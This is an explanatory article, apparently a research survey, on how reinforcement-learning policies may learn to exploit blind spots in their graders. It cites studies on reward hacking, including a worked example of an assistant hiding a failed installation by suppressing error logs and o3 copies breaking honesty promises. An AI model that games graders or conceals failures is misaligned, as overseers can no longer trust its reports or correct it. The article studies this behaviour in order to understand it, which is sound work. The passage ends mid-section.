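# Can a policy learn where its evaluator stops paying attention?

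## How a model is trained against a grader, and what a blind spot is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and it shapes much of how the resulting assistants answer questions, write code and refuse requests. The scores may come from a person, a second model or a program that runs tests. Researchers call this source the grader or evaluator. They call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs.

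No grader checks everything. Tests give no information about the inputs they omit, and a person with three minutes to grade a long answer will skip parts of it. Researchers disagree about whether errors in the unchecked parts only persist during training or accumulate. A capable enough model might also work out which parts are unchecked.

### The training loop

In each round, the policy produces several answers to the same prompt and the grader scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly, making answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

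Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran a small version of this loop many times. Their policies, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, had to answer a short factual question or reply "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if the grader rejected it, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only when the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions and 120 adjustment steps.

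That study used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy gives a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO weights each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the grader accepts two of eight answers, giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the grader accepts all eight, or none, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

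Both accepted answers get +1.73, even if one is correct and the other is a mistake the grader missed. GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) make the same point formally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Training maximises the total probability of acceptance, regardless of how that total divides between correct answers and accepted errors.

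The policy also doesn't need access to the grader's code or instructions. Repeated reward is enough, according to *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), because the loop makes answers more or less frequent based only on their scores. But reward can only select among answers the policy already gives at least occasionally, so a mistake the grader would accept can't be reinforced if the policy never makes it.

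### Kinds of grader

People are the original graders and the most expensive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is the score an output would get from a complete and correct check, in practice one done by experts with no time limit. The human reward is the score individual people give when they are short of time. The training reward is usually a cheap automatic imitation of the human reward.

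That imitation is typically a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher number. The policy then trains against this model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model reproduces the people's oversights and adds mistakes of its own.

An LLM judge skips the imitation step. It is a language model that reads the question and the answer and returns a verdict, or a probability that the answer is correct. Often it works from a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. If naming the right drug has a weight of 3 and mentioning side effects a weight of 1, an answer that names the drug but leaves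 out the side effects gets three quarters of the available reward, whatever else it contains.

For mathematics and code, developers can train models against answer keys and test suites, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These graders make mistakes even though they look objective. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Some developers add a monitor, a second grader that checks for misconduct rather than quality.

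### The penalty that keeps the policy near its start

Most recipes do not maximise reward alone. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this phase of training. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how differently the two distribute probability over answers, and β sets how much that difference costs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers use the penalty with verifiable rewards too, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, though not uniformly. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, found that a weak penalty or none at all could work better for mathematics, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Even without an explicit penalty,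 the usual practice of clipping each update keeps the policy from moving far in a single step, as *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows.

The penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether the change is a mistake or an improvement, so a large β restricts both. Moya and colleagues show that the penalty therefore cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers.

### What a blind spot is

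A blind spot is a set of outputs, or parts of outputs, on which the grader's verdict does not reflect true quality. Blind spots can arise in three ways, which require different repairs.

Sometimes the grader does not receive the material it needs. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An LLM judge that received only the reply found no fault with it in three independent runs. When given the passages, the same judge flagged the error. A more capable judge does not make up for missing material. On one benchmark, Kumar and colleagues found that the best of three judges without the sources reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5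 is chance, while the worst of the three with the sources reached 0.775. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, mathematically model the same situation with a human grader.

In other cases the grader has the material but its check does not cover it. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest of each problem's tests, which averaged 34, because the people they observed wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. A program that failed on large inputs could still earn full reward. A rubric has the same gap when it omits a kind of failure.

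The remaining possibility is that the grader checks and gets it wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared candidate graders with a panel of three stronger models on individual rubric criteria. In 37.1% of all its verdicts on medical criteria, the weakest candidate gave credit where the panel's majority refused it; the strongest did so in 4.4%. A common mistake was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of graders that handle images as well as text, found that the grader sometimes named the error in its written justification but left the score unchanged.

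Not checking and misjudging are hard to tell apart in practice. When a language model credits an answer for being on the right topic, it is hard to tell from outside whether the model compared the precise claim and erred or never compared it. The distinction still matters for fixing the grader, because a better judge can help with wrong verdicts but can't supply a criterion missing from the rubric.

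### False accepts and false rejects

A grader can pass a bad output (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject). Studies use "blind spot" for both errors, which makes their findings look more comparable than they are.

The blind spots in Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) are false accepts, which are wrong answers that the judge passes. He trained models on school mathematics against an LLM judge with no answer key, in a format that kept accuracy low by suppressing their reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Yue and Vance use the term for false rejects, which are correct answers that the judge fails. One of their judges rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the policy afterwards replied "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known.

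Whether a judge errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones often depends only on its threshold. At its default setting, a judge in Yue and Vance's study accepted 70 to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong. At the strictest setting, it accepted only answers that it gave a probability above 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it gave 0.96.

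Errors get past the grader only through false accepts. False rejects cause a different problem, because they teach the policy to withhold or rephrase good output. They are indirectly relevant to relocation because they show what kinds of patterns in a grader's verdicts a policy can learn.

### Four things that can happen to errors

In a hypothetical example, a policy writes 1,000 short passages, each with figures and citations. The grader compares the figures with a table and never opens the cited documents. Before training, the passages contain 50 wrong figures and 50 wrong citations.

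| Outcome after training | Errors in checked parts | Errors in unchecked parts |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven improvement | 20 | 50 |
| Relocation | 20 | 80 |
| Concealment | 20 | 80, and harder to notice |
| Conditional conduct | 20 | few if the policy takes citations to be under check, many if not |

The grader records a fall from 50 to 20 in every row. To tell the rows apart, someone has to open the citations as part of a hidden check, which tests true quality and does not affect the reward.

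Even then, uneven improvement is easy to mistake for relocation. If total errors fall from 100 to 70 but the number in unchecked parts stays at 50, the share in unchecked parts rises from half to 71%. Relocation requires that number to rise, for example from 50 to 80, and preferably the number per citation too, since longer passages contain more of everything. Mahmoud and colleagues report something close to relocation. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original, and answers became more complete but less factually correct. The gains also came with longer answers that made more claims, so the pattern alone does not show that individual claims became less reliable.

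Identifying concealment requires a second measurement, of how often a reader catches the errors. Suppose a reader with ten minutes and the documents at hand catches 40 of the original 50 wrong citations but only 24 of the later 80. Concealment in this sense doesn't require intention, since selection for errors that pass would be enough. It doesn't require relocation either. In Zhou's experiment, the number of wrong answers barely changed, but the share of them that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% for one model. If training removes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, the average remaining error is harder to spot even though no individual error has changed. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by comparing human mistakes on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

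Conditional conduct is the hardest to measure, because a policy that recognises the hidden check will score well on it. The best evidence that conduct can depend on beliefs about a grader comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model and trained copies of it on documents describing what its grader rewards. The copy trained on documents describing a reward for finishing the task broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained on documents describing a reward for honesty. They call this reward-seeking. It concerns what the grader rewards rather than whether anyone is checking, so it is related to the fourth row but not quite an instance of it.

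### Three views, and what divides them

One view is that optimisation alone is enough for a policy to learn a grader's blind spots. An error the grader accepts earns the same reward as a correct answer, so training can strengthen such errors wherever the policy already produces them, even if the policy doesn't represent the grader.

A more modest view is that policies learn only broad habits. Yue and Vance found that a grader's verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to new questions, but its uncertainty about a whole type of question did carry over.

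Others hold that capable models work out what the grader checks and act on it. Such a model could infer that a blind spot exists and exploit it without ever having earned reward from it.

The effect of grader errors on training depends heavily on whether the errors are predictable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reversed a fifth of the rewards at random, and the direction of training still agreed with the direction from correct rewards. When it reversed the same share according to a rule about answer length, agreement fell to 0.29, where 1 is full agreement.

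Another question is whether training finds the mistakes a grader accepts, since a policy must happen to make such a mistake often enough for reward to reinforce it. It is also unclear whether better graders remove the problem. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a stronger grader reduced the exploitation but did not end it.

Moya and colleagues proved that the complete record of a training run, including every prompt, answer, score and parameter, looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Any test for adaptation to a grader therefore needs information about correctness from outside that record.

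## The case that optimisation alone is enough

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one closer to the goal. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand tricking its evaluators by only appearing to grasp a ball, but nothing in the training required the policy to know that it had evaluators. The policy began by moving the hand at random, and a reward model trained on people's choices scored the movements. As Lang and Forré recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), people sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it, so that position earned reward. The researchers fixed the problem by adding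 thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

People also judged very little of the behaviour directly. In a related backflip task, they spent under an hour on comparisons while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. The reward model scored the rest, so it could repeat a human misjudgement many times.

A stranger case from the same year involved CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate images from one style to another by training two networks together. In this case, one network turned aerial photographs into maps and the other turned the maps back into photographs. Training rewarded both maps that looked real and round trips that returned the original photograph. But photographs with different roof colours and trees can share the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't carry enough information for the return trip. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler found in *CycleGAN,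 a Master of Steganography* (2017) that the first network hid the missing details in the map as faint variation between neighbouring pixels. Black dots on a white roof came back exactly, although the roof looked solid grey on the map. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, or saving the map as a JPEG, was enough to ruin the reconstruction.

Image networks like CycleGAN do not reason about who is checking them. Training produced faint patterns because they improved the round-trip reconstruction and the realism check did not detect them. This is a weaker precedent for language models than it looks, because CycleGAN's training calculates, for every pixel, which small change would improve the reconstruction. A policy that learns from scores does not get this information.

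### Accepted errors grow along with correct answers

The simplest version of the argument relies only on the training loop. Suppose a policy answers the same question 1,000 times. It gives 100 correct answers, 50 wrong answers that the grader accepts, and 850 wrong answers that the grader rejects. Because the correct answers and the accepted errors earn the same reward, training should multiply both by about the same factor. If training continues until the grader accepts every answer, about 667 of 1,000 answers will be correct and 333 will be wrong.

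Total errors fall from 900 to 333, but accepted errors rise almost sevenfold, even though the policy never favours them over correct answers. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy scales the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers to a question by exactly the same factor, whether they are correct answers or accepted errors. A real run will drift from this because it trains on only a sample of answers.

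The ratio of correct answers to accepted errors stays at two to one throughout. It can get worse only if accepted errors are easier to produce than correct answers, or look better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, expect them to be easier to produce. They argue that every grader reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same. Optimisation then moves the policy towards whatever earns the score with the least effort. They offer this as a hypothesis that would unify many observed failures, and the part about effort is easy to work out in a small model.

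### When checked and unchecked work compete

Suppose a policy writes an answer in two parts and has 10 units of effort to divide between them. Effort could be words, tool calls or computation. The quality of each part is the square root of the effort spent on it, so the first units help most:

true quality = √e₁ + √e₂

grade = √e₁ + a√e₂

Here *a* is the grader's weight on the second part. When the split of effort maximises the grade, moving a little effort from one part to the other does not change the grade, so e₂ = a²e₁.

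| How the grader reads | Effort on part 1 | Effort on part 2 | Expected grade | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts in full (a = 1) | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Part 1 in full, part 2 at one fifth (a = 0.2) | 9.62 | 0.38 | 3.22 | 3.72 |
| Each part with probability 0.6 | 5 | 5 | 2.68 | 4.47 |

When *a* is 0.2, an even split of effort would get a grade of 2.68. Moving nearly all the effort to the first part raises the grade to 3.22 but lowers true quality from 4.47 to 3.72. This is relocation, because the first part gets better while the second gets much worse. Mild inattention does little harm in this model. At *a* = 0.8, the effort splits 6.1 to 3.9 and true quality drops by less than 1%.

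The last row shows the effect of reading at random. A grader that reads all of part 1 and a fifth of part 2 does 1.2 units of reading. Reading each part with probability 0.6 requires the same amount on average, but both parts carry equal weight in the expected grade, so the even split returns. The grade falls because the grader leaves more of part 1 unread, so comparing grades across rows reveals little about which answers are better.

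Random reading works only if the policy cannot tell in advance which part the grader will read. It also makes single grades noisier, which slows learning. It helps only with material that the grader judges correctly after reading it, so it would not have helped with the robot hand, where people watched the clips and still got them wrong.

The general result comes from an economics paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which models an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity and creative thinking to teach whatever the test covered. In the main model, the burden on the employee depends only on total effort, so a stronger reward for one task always draws some attention from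 the others.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract in such a case can be a fixed wage with no performance pay. This holds when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, as building work might be if the builder finished on time but ignored every detail. The result also assumes that people will do some work without any incentive. The nearest counterpart in training is a reward that never varies, which leaves the policy unchanged. By the same reasoning, a developer who can't check an essential quality would not train on the checkable one, or would train on it only lightly.

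An employee can plan around an evaluation, as a teacher can who knows what is on the test. On the optimisation-only view, a policy does no planning, and the training algorithm selects its behaviour. The economic results about employees therefore apply to policies only to the extent that training comes close to finding the highest-scoring behaviour.

They also need the parts to compete for effort. If each part had its own supply, rewarding the first would not reduce effort on the second, and the result would be uneven improvement rather than relocation. How far a language model faces a limit on total effort is an empirical question. Length limits and computing budgets are real, but training can also make a model better at everything. In the example, the second part gets 1/26 of the total when *a* is 0.2, so that improvement would have to raise total effort from 10 to 130 to bring the second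 part back to 5.

### How bad it can get

The grader in the example gave the second part a little weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, considered a stand-in objective that leaves some qualities out completely. The optimiser has limited resources, so it can't raise every quality at once. They proved that if the process settles, every omitted quality ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted quality were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on something the objective counts, and score higher.

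One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total value of 16. As optimisation raises revenue and engagement equally, total value climbs to 20, when all four are at 5. A developer who measured total value halfway through would have seen only improvement. Total value then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero. The starting numbers are invented, but the rise and fall matches what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found.

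A further theorem gives the conditions under which the loss is unbounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted quality must be able to fall very low. The result applies to any optimiser that keeps optimising, whatever its method or knowledge. Language-model training rarely does this, because runs end and penalties or clipped updates keep the policy near its starting point. A real run may therefore not get close to the limit the theorem describes.

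Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for remedies. If the robot can hold the omitted qualities fixed, gains on the objective are real gains, though this is hard to arrange for qualities that nobody has listed. Otherwise, a person can keep replacing the objective. Near any given state, a higher score means higher value if the objective covers the qualities that matter most there and the robot wastes nothing, but the person has to change the objective before the state moves too far.

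Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic model directly to AI training. They assume that the policy behaves as if it put weight λ on the grader's reward and 1 − λ on the true goal. A quality the grader doesn't check then gets only 1 − λ of its proper weight. If λ is 0.8 and the grader weights the checked part correctly, the checked and unchecked parts of the earlier example get weights of 1 and 0.2, as in the second row of the table. They prove that an unchecked quality never gets more effort than it should, and normally gets less. The policy doesn't have to calculate anything, because the model only has to describe its behaviour.

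Measuring λ is harder than they suggest. They propose comparing behaviour under evaluation with behaviour outside it, which works for a policy that can tell the two apart. But a policy that has merely acquired bad habits behaves the same way in both, so the comparison would give a λ near zero even if training had badly distorted the policy.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. Suppose a fifth of the pairs interact. Counting each tool and each interacting pair, ten tools then need 19 checks and a hundred tools need 1,090. One check per tool would cover 53% of the checks needed for ten tools, but only 9% for a hundred. The conclusion depends on their assumption that every check takes separate effort. A single test of the final result may catch many bad interactions, although it will not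 show which one caused the failure.

### When errors look better than they are

In the effort model, unchecked work merely earns too little reward, whereas the robot hand earned reward for something that had not happened. Lang and colleagues built a theory for cases like the robot hand's, in which the errors an evaluator accepts look better than they are.

In their model a policy produces a sequence of events, and the grader sees only part of it, such as a log file. From what is visible, the grader forms a belief about what happened, meaning a probability for each possible sequence. The grader then compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues define four quantities:

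- J is the average true value of what the policy does.
- J_obs is the average value that the grader would assign after seeing only the visible part.
- Overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which the grader rates the policy's results too high. A result that the grader rates too low counts as zero.
- Underestimation error, E⁻, is the same for results that the grader rates too low.

Ordinary RLHF treats the grader's choices as if they reflected everything that happened. If comparisons are unlimited and the same events always look the same to the grader, the best policy by RLHF's standard is the one with the highest J_obs.

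Lang and colleagues then name two ways for this to go wrong, both defined by comparing the trained policy with a reference policy. In *deceptive inflation*, the grader overestimates the trained policy more, and J_obs is higher. In *overjustification*, the grader underestimates the trained policy less, but J is lower, because the policy has given up real value to make its work look as good as it is. They use a definition of deception that requires no plan, only the systematic production of false beliefs for some end other than the truth.

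Their main theorem, Theorem 4.5, compares a policy that is best by J with one that is best by J_obs. If the same events always look the same and neither policy is best by the other's standard, the J_obs policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy,

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

because the gap between apparent and true value is whatever the grader overestimates minus whatever the grader underestimates. Going from the truly best policy to the apparently best one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side grows. The right side must grow too, which means that E⁺ rises or E⁻ falls.

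The theorem mostly classifies the ways a policy can look better while being worse. It doesn't show how often that happens or how much value is lost. A high E⁺ alone also doesn't show that training led to a bad choice. In one of the paper's examples, the grader overrates an action that is also the best one available.

### Hiding a failed installation

In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on a graphics card, with either normal logging or error messages suppressed. The grader reads only the log. A successful installation appears in the log whether or not error messages are suppressed. If the log does not mention CUDA, the assistant may have stopped after the drivers or may have hidden a failed installation.

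In an invented example, half of all installations fail, and a visible failure lowers the grade by 5 compared with stopping early. When the log does not mention CUDA, the grader assigns a probability of 0.2 to a hidden failure, so it lowers the grade by only 0.2 × 5 = 1. Hiding a failure therefore raises the grade by 4, and hiding every failure raises the expected grade by 0.5 × 4 = 2.

So far the user has lost nothing, because in these numbers a hidden failure is no worse than a visible one. Hiding is therefore among the policies with the highest true value, and the theorem does not apply. Now suppose a hidden failure is worse by 1, because the user has to discover it alone. Hiding still raises the expected grade by 0.5 × (5 − 0.2 × 6) = 1.9, but it lowers true value by 0.5. The overestimation error is the sum of these two amounts, 2.4. Honest logging would score better only if the grader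 put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

A suspicious grader causes a different problem. Suppose only one installation in ten succeeds, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. If success is worth 10 more than stopping and the drivers are worth 1, the true value of stopping is 1 and the average value of an open attempt is −2.5. But a grader who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 0.9 will rate stopping at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. The open attempt then looks better, so training favours an installation that will probably fail over stopping and leaving the log silent. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value by 3.5.

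These sums hold the grader's belief fixed while the policy changes. If the assistant always hides its failures, every log that doesn't mention CUDA comes from a hidden failure, so the grader should put the probability of one at 1 rather than 0.2. If the grader knew this, hiding would lower the average score by 0.5, exactly as much as it lowers the true average reward. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that J_obs equals J if the grader knows the policy and reasons perfectly about how the world works, even if the grader sees nothing at all. They call this assumption unrealistic, but the result suggests that a frozen reward model is especially vulnerable to hiding, because its scores rely on a belief formed before the policy changed.

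### Interpreting the feedback correctly

One possible fix is to account for the grader's limited view. If the system correctly models the grader as believing that the hand had grasped the ball, it can count the approval as approval of grasping.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases, with a simulated grader whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them, while the version that modelled the grader's view found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to determine which policy was best.

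In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the grader thinks both cases are equally likely and values both at 11. The feedback depends only on the average of the two values, so it would be the same if normal success were worth 1 and success with suppressed errors were worth 21. A system that inferred the second pair of values would learn to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the grader's beliefs. More feedback of the same kind can't help, because it would fit both pairs equally well.

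Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined after all possible comparisons the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the values that averages out to zero under the grader's belief, whatever the grader sees, and that could also come from assigning a reward to each state. In a second installation example, where the assistant could choose to produce a longer log, the comparisons fully determined the values, so there was no ambiguity. In such cases, small mistakes in the model of the grader's belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

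Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events. They propose modelling a grader's belief as a set of features instead, such as how far the ball seems to be grasped. The ambiguity disappears if the grader's beliefs vary enough, across everything the grader might see, to separate all the combinations of features that can occur. No one has a list of the features people use, so they suggest using large pretrained models to supply them. The proposal is theoretical, and they leave the empirical work to others.

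### Whether training gets there

The theorem describes the best policies by two standards, but it doesn't show that training reaches either of them. Lang and colleagues' experiments don't show this either, because they used value iteration, which directly computes the best policy in a small world. Their simulated assistant started hiding errors at exactly the predicted level of suspicion. That confirms the algebra, but an assistant that learns by trial and error would have to try hiding an error before it could learn to do so.

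How likely that is depends on the starting model. If a policy suppresses errors once in a million attempts and a training run samples 100,000 attempts, there is about a 10% chance that the run includes even one case. That case would then have to change the policy enough to produce more. A habit is much more likely to develop if it can grow in small steps. For example, a policy already reports failures with varying frankness, and if slightly vaguer reports get slightly better grades, each round of training can build on the one before. The robot hand could probably learn in small steps too, since arm positions vary continuously and many of them partly block the view.

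The case for optimisation alone is strongest when the grader's mistakes stay the same throughout training and the policy already makes the errors fairly often, or can reach them gradually. It is much weaker for a rare trick that is rewarded only when complete. The argument also leaves out how rewards on some questions change the answers to others. A language model never trains on most of the questions it will face, so its answers depend heavily on what it generalises from the ones it trains on. Later experiments with time-limited human graders test the argument on real language models.

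## The case that policies learn only broad habits

A policy can get errors past a grader on questions outside its training only if it has learned something general about where the grader goes wrong. Yue and Vance measured, across 814 training runs, how much of a grader's behaviour carries over to new questions. Very little of the detail carried over, but some broad tendencies did and even grew.

Yue and Vance trained two policies, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on the trivia task described earlier, where "I don't know" earns half as much as an accepted answer. The graders included an answer key, five open LLM judges about the same size as the policies, and a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also built graders with hand-placed errors. After training, they tested each policy on about 750 new questions.

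### Accepted mistakes stay with their questions

A lenient judge accepts some wrong answers, and the policy learns to repeat them. Yue and Vance checked whether a policy's own judge accepted its wrong answers more often than the other judges did. It did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new questions, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

One of the hand-built graders had no pattern to learn. It put each question and wrong answer through a hash function, which turns text into an effectively arbitrary number, and accepted a fixed 35% of the pairs. Once the policies were trained, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of their wrong answers to training questions but only 35 to 36% of their wrong answers to new ones, which is chance level. The policies had memorised particular answers. Among the wrong answers that the untrained Qwen policy gave in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts,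 26% of those the grader accepted became the policy's final answer, compared with 0.5% of those it rejected.

This memorising depends on repetition. Each question normally came up about five times in a run. When Yue and Vance varied that number, the first repeat raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 12 points, and by the fifth time a question came up the rise was 24 to 28 points. A hundred more training steps without more repeats added at most 3 points. A developer who shows each prompt only once should therefore see less of even this local effect.

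The effects of correct verdicts were almost as local. A policy trained with the answer key could in principle learn which of its own answers to trust. Yue and Vance compared such policies with a simple rule applied to the untrained policy. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where the answers agree least, at the same rate as the trained policy. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those trained with a judge that could see the reference answers scored 1.0 above it, but both of these gains were within the margin of error. Training with the grader's knowledge corrected about one in a hundred answers to new questions. If accurate information about single answers hardly carries over to new questions, scattered information about a grader's mistakes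 is unlikely to carry over any better.

A score also carries very little information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that pass-or-fail rewards provide at most one useful bit per sampled answer. Yue and Vance's runs graded at most 30,720 answers each (120 steps, 32 questions per step and 8 answers per question), so the verdicts in a whole run contain less than 4 kilobytes of information. That is enough to encode a few rules and some memorised answers, but not a judge's errors across all of trivia. However, commercial runs produce far more verdicts, and the limit applies only to what reward adds to the knowledge a model already has.

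### What a policy can use without its grader

When the policy answers a new question, the grader is absent. The policy has only the question, its own confidence and the answer it is writing, so a grading error can influence it only through something visible in these. To compare different errors, Yue and Vance divide each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| What the grader's errors followed | Kind of error | Share carried over |
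|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary hash of question and answer | False accepts | 1% |
| A random half of the questions of every type | False rejects | 4% |
| Mistakes particular to one judge | False accepts | 9% |
| A strict judge's own rejections | False rejects | 17–27% |
| Mistakes that all the judges share | False accepts | 26% |
| Length of the answer | False accepts | 67% |
| Particular types of question | False rejects | 77–87% |

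False accepts and false rejects appear at both ends of the scale. Yue and Vance hypothesized that false rejects carry over more because they are more predictable, but their direct test did not support this. That result matters for relocation, which depends on false accepts. The 9% figure is a low estimate of how far false accepts can spread because it leaves out mistakes the judges share. Those carried over at 26%, mostly through the form of the answer and the kind of question.

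An answer's form, such as its length, carries over easily to new questions because it does not depend on what is asked. One hand-built grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, and long answers spread to new questions in all 8 runs. The effect can also help. With a judge based on the open model OLMo, the Llama policy began to answer one set of questions in full sentences and corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes.

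In a commercial model, a habit of style also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the reward for a "Nerdy" personality. That reward scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. It applied only when the personality was on, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it was off. OpenAI also used some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, so the habit did not spread through reward alone.

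### Errors that are easy to trigger

The same division appears in arithmetic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained policies to add and subtract decimals, using a grader that was perfect except for errors they chose to add. A small Qwen policy reached 85.6% accuracy when the grader made no errors, and still reached 82.2% when it accepted half of all wrong answers at random. Random errors leave no pattern to learn, which is also why *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) treats simulated monitors with random errors as unhackable.

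When the grader instead accepted any answer that contained the name of a certain programming language, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The policy wrote text that looked like code and then made up the result, rather than just adding the word to correct working. Rewarding one word had therefore taught the policy a whole way of answering. The same pattern held in a model with 32 billion parameters.

But policies ignored the same word when it worked only half the time. They also did little to exploit a grader that accepted wrong answers within a certain range of lengths, unless that range was wide or close to the length their answers tended towards anyway.

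How often the policy already makes a mistake matters as much as how often the grader accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 known kinds of empty or irrelevant answer that LLM judges sometimes accept. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their original policy were of these kinds, and it exploited none of them within 300 training steps. They then fine-tuned the policy to make the 14 kinds more common, with each kind making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. For each kind, they multiplied the rate at which the policy produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest product spread first in all 12 of the main runs where any kind spread, whereas the kind with the highest acceptance rate spread first in 6 of them.

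These policies began with what they already did, whereas a policy that knew the judge's weakest point would have exploited it first. They could still switch patterns later. In three of the four runs with two of these patterns, the second, which the judge accepted more often, replaced the first. Lyu and colleagues measured all this on held-out problems. Mistakes that the judge accepted spread to those problems because an empty answer works equally well on any question.

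### The capitals of former states

Yue and Vance's most striking result came from false rejects of a whole kind of question. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, and the untrained Llama policy answered 12 of them correctly. For the test, Yue and Vance listed 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. The Llama policy already gave the correct capital for 187 of the former states and all 65 of the present-day ones.

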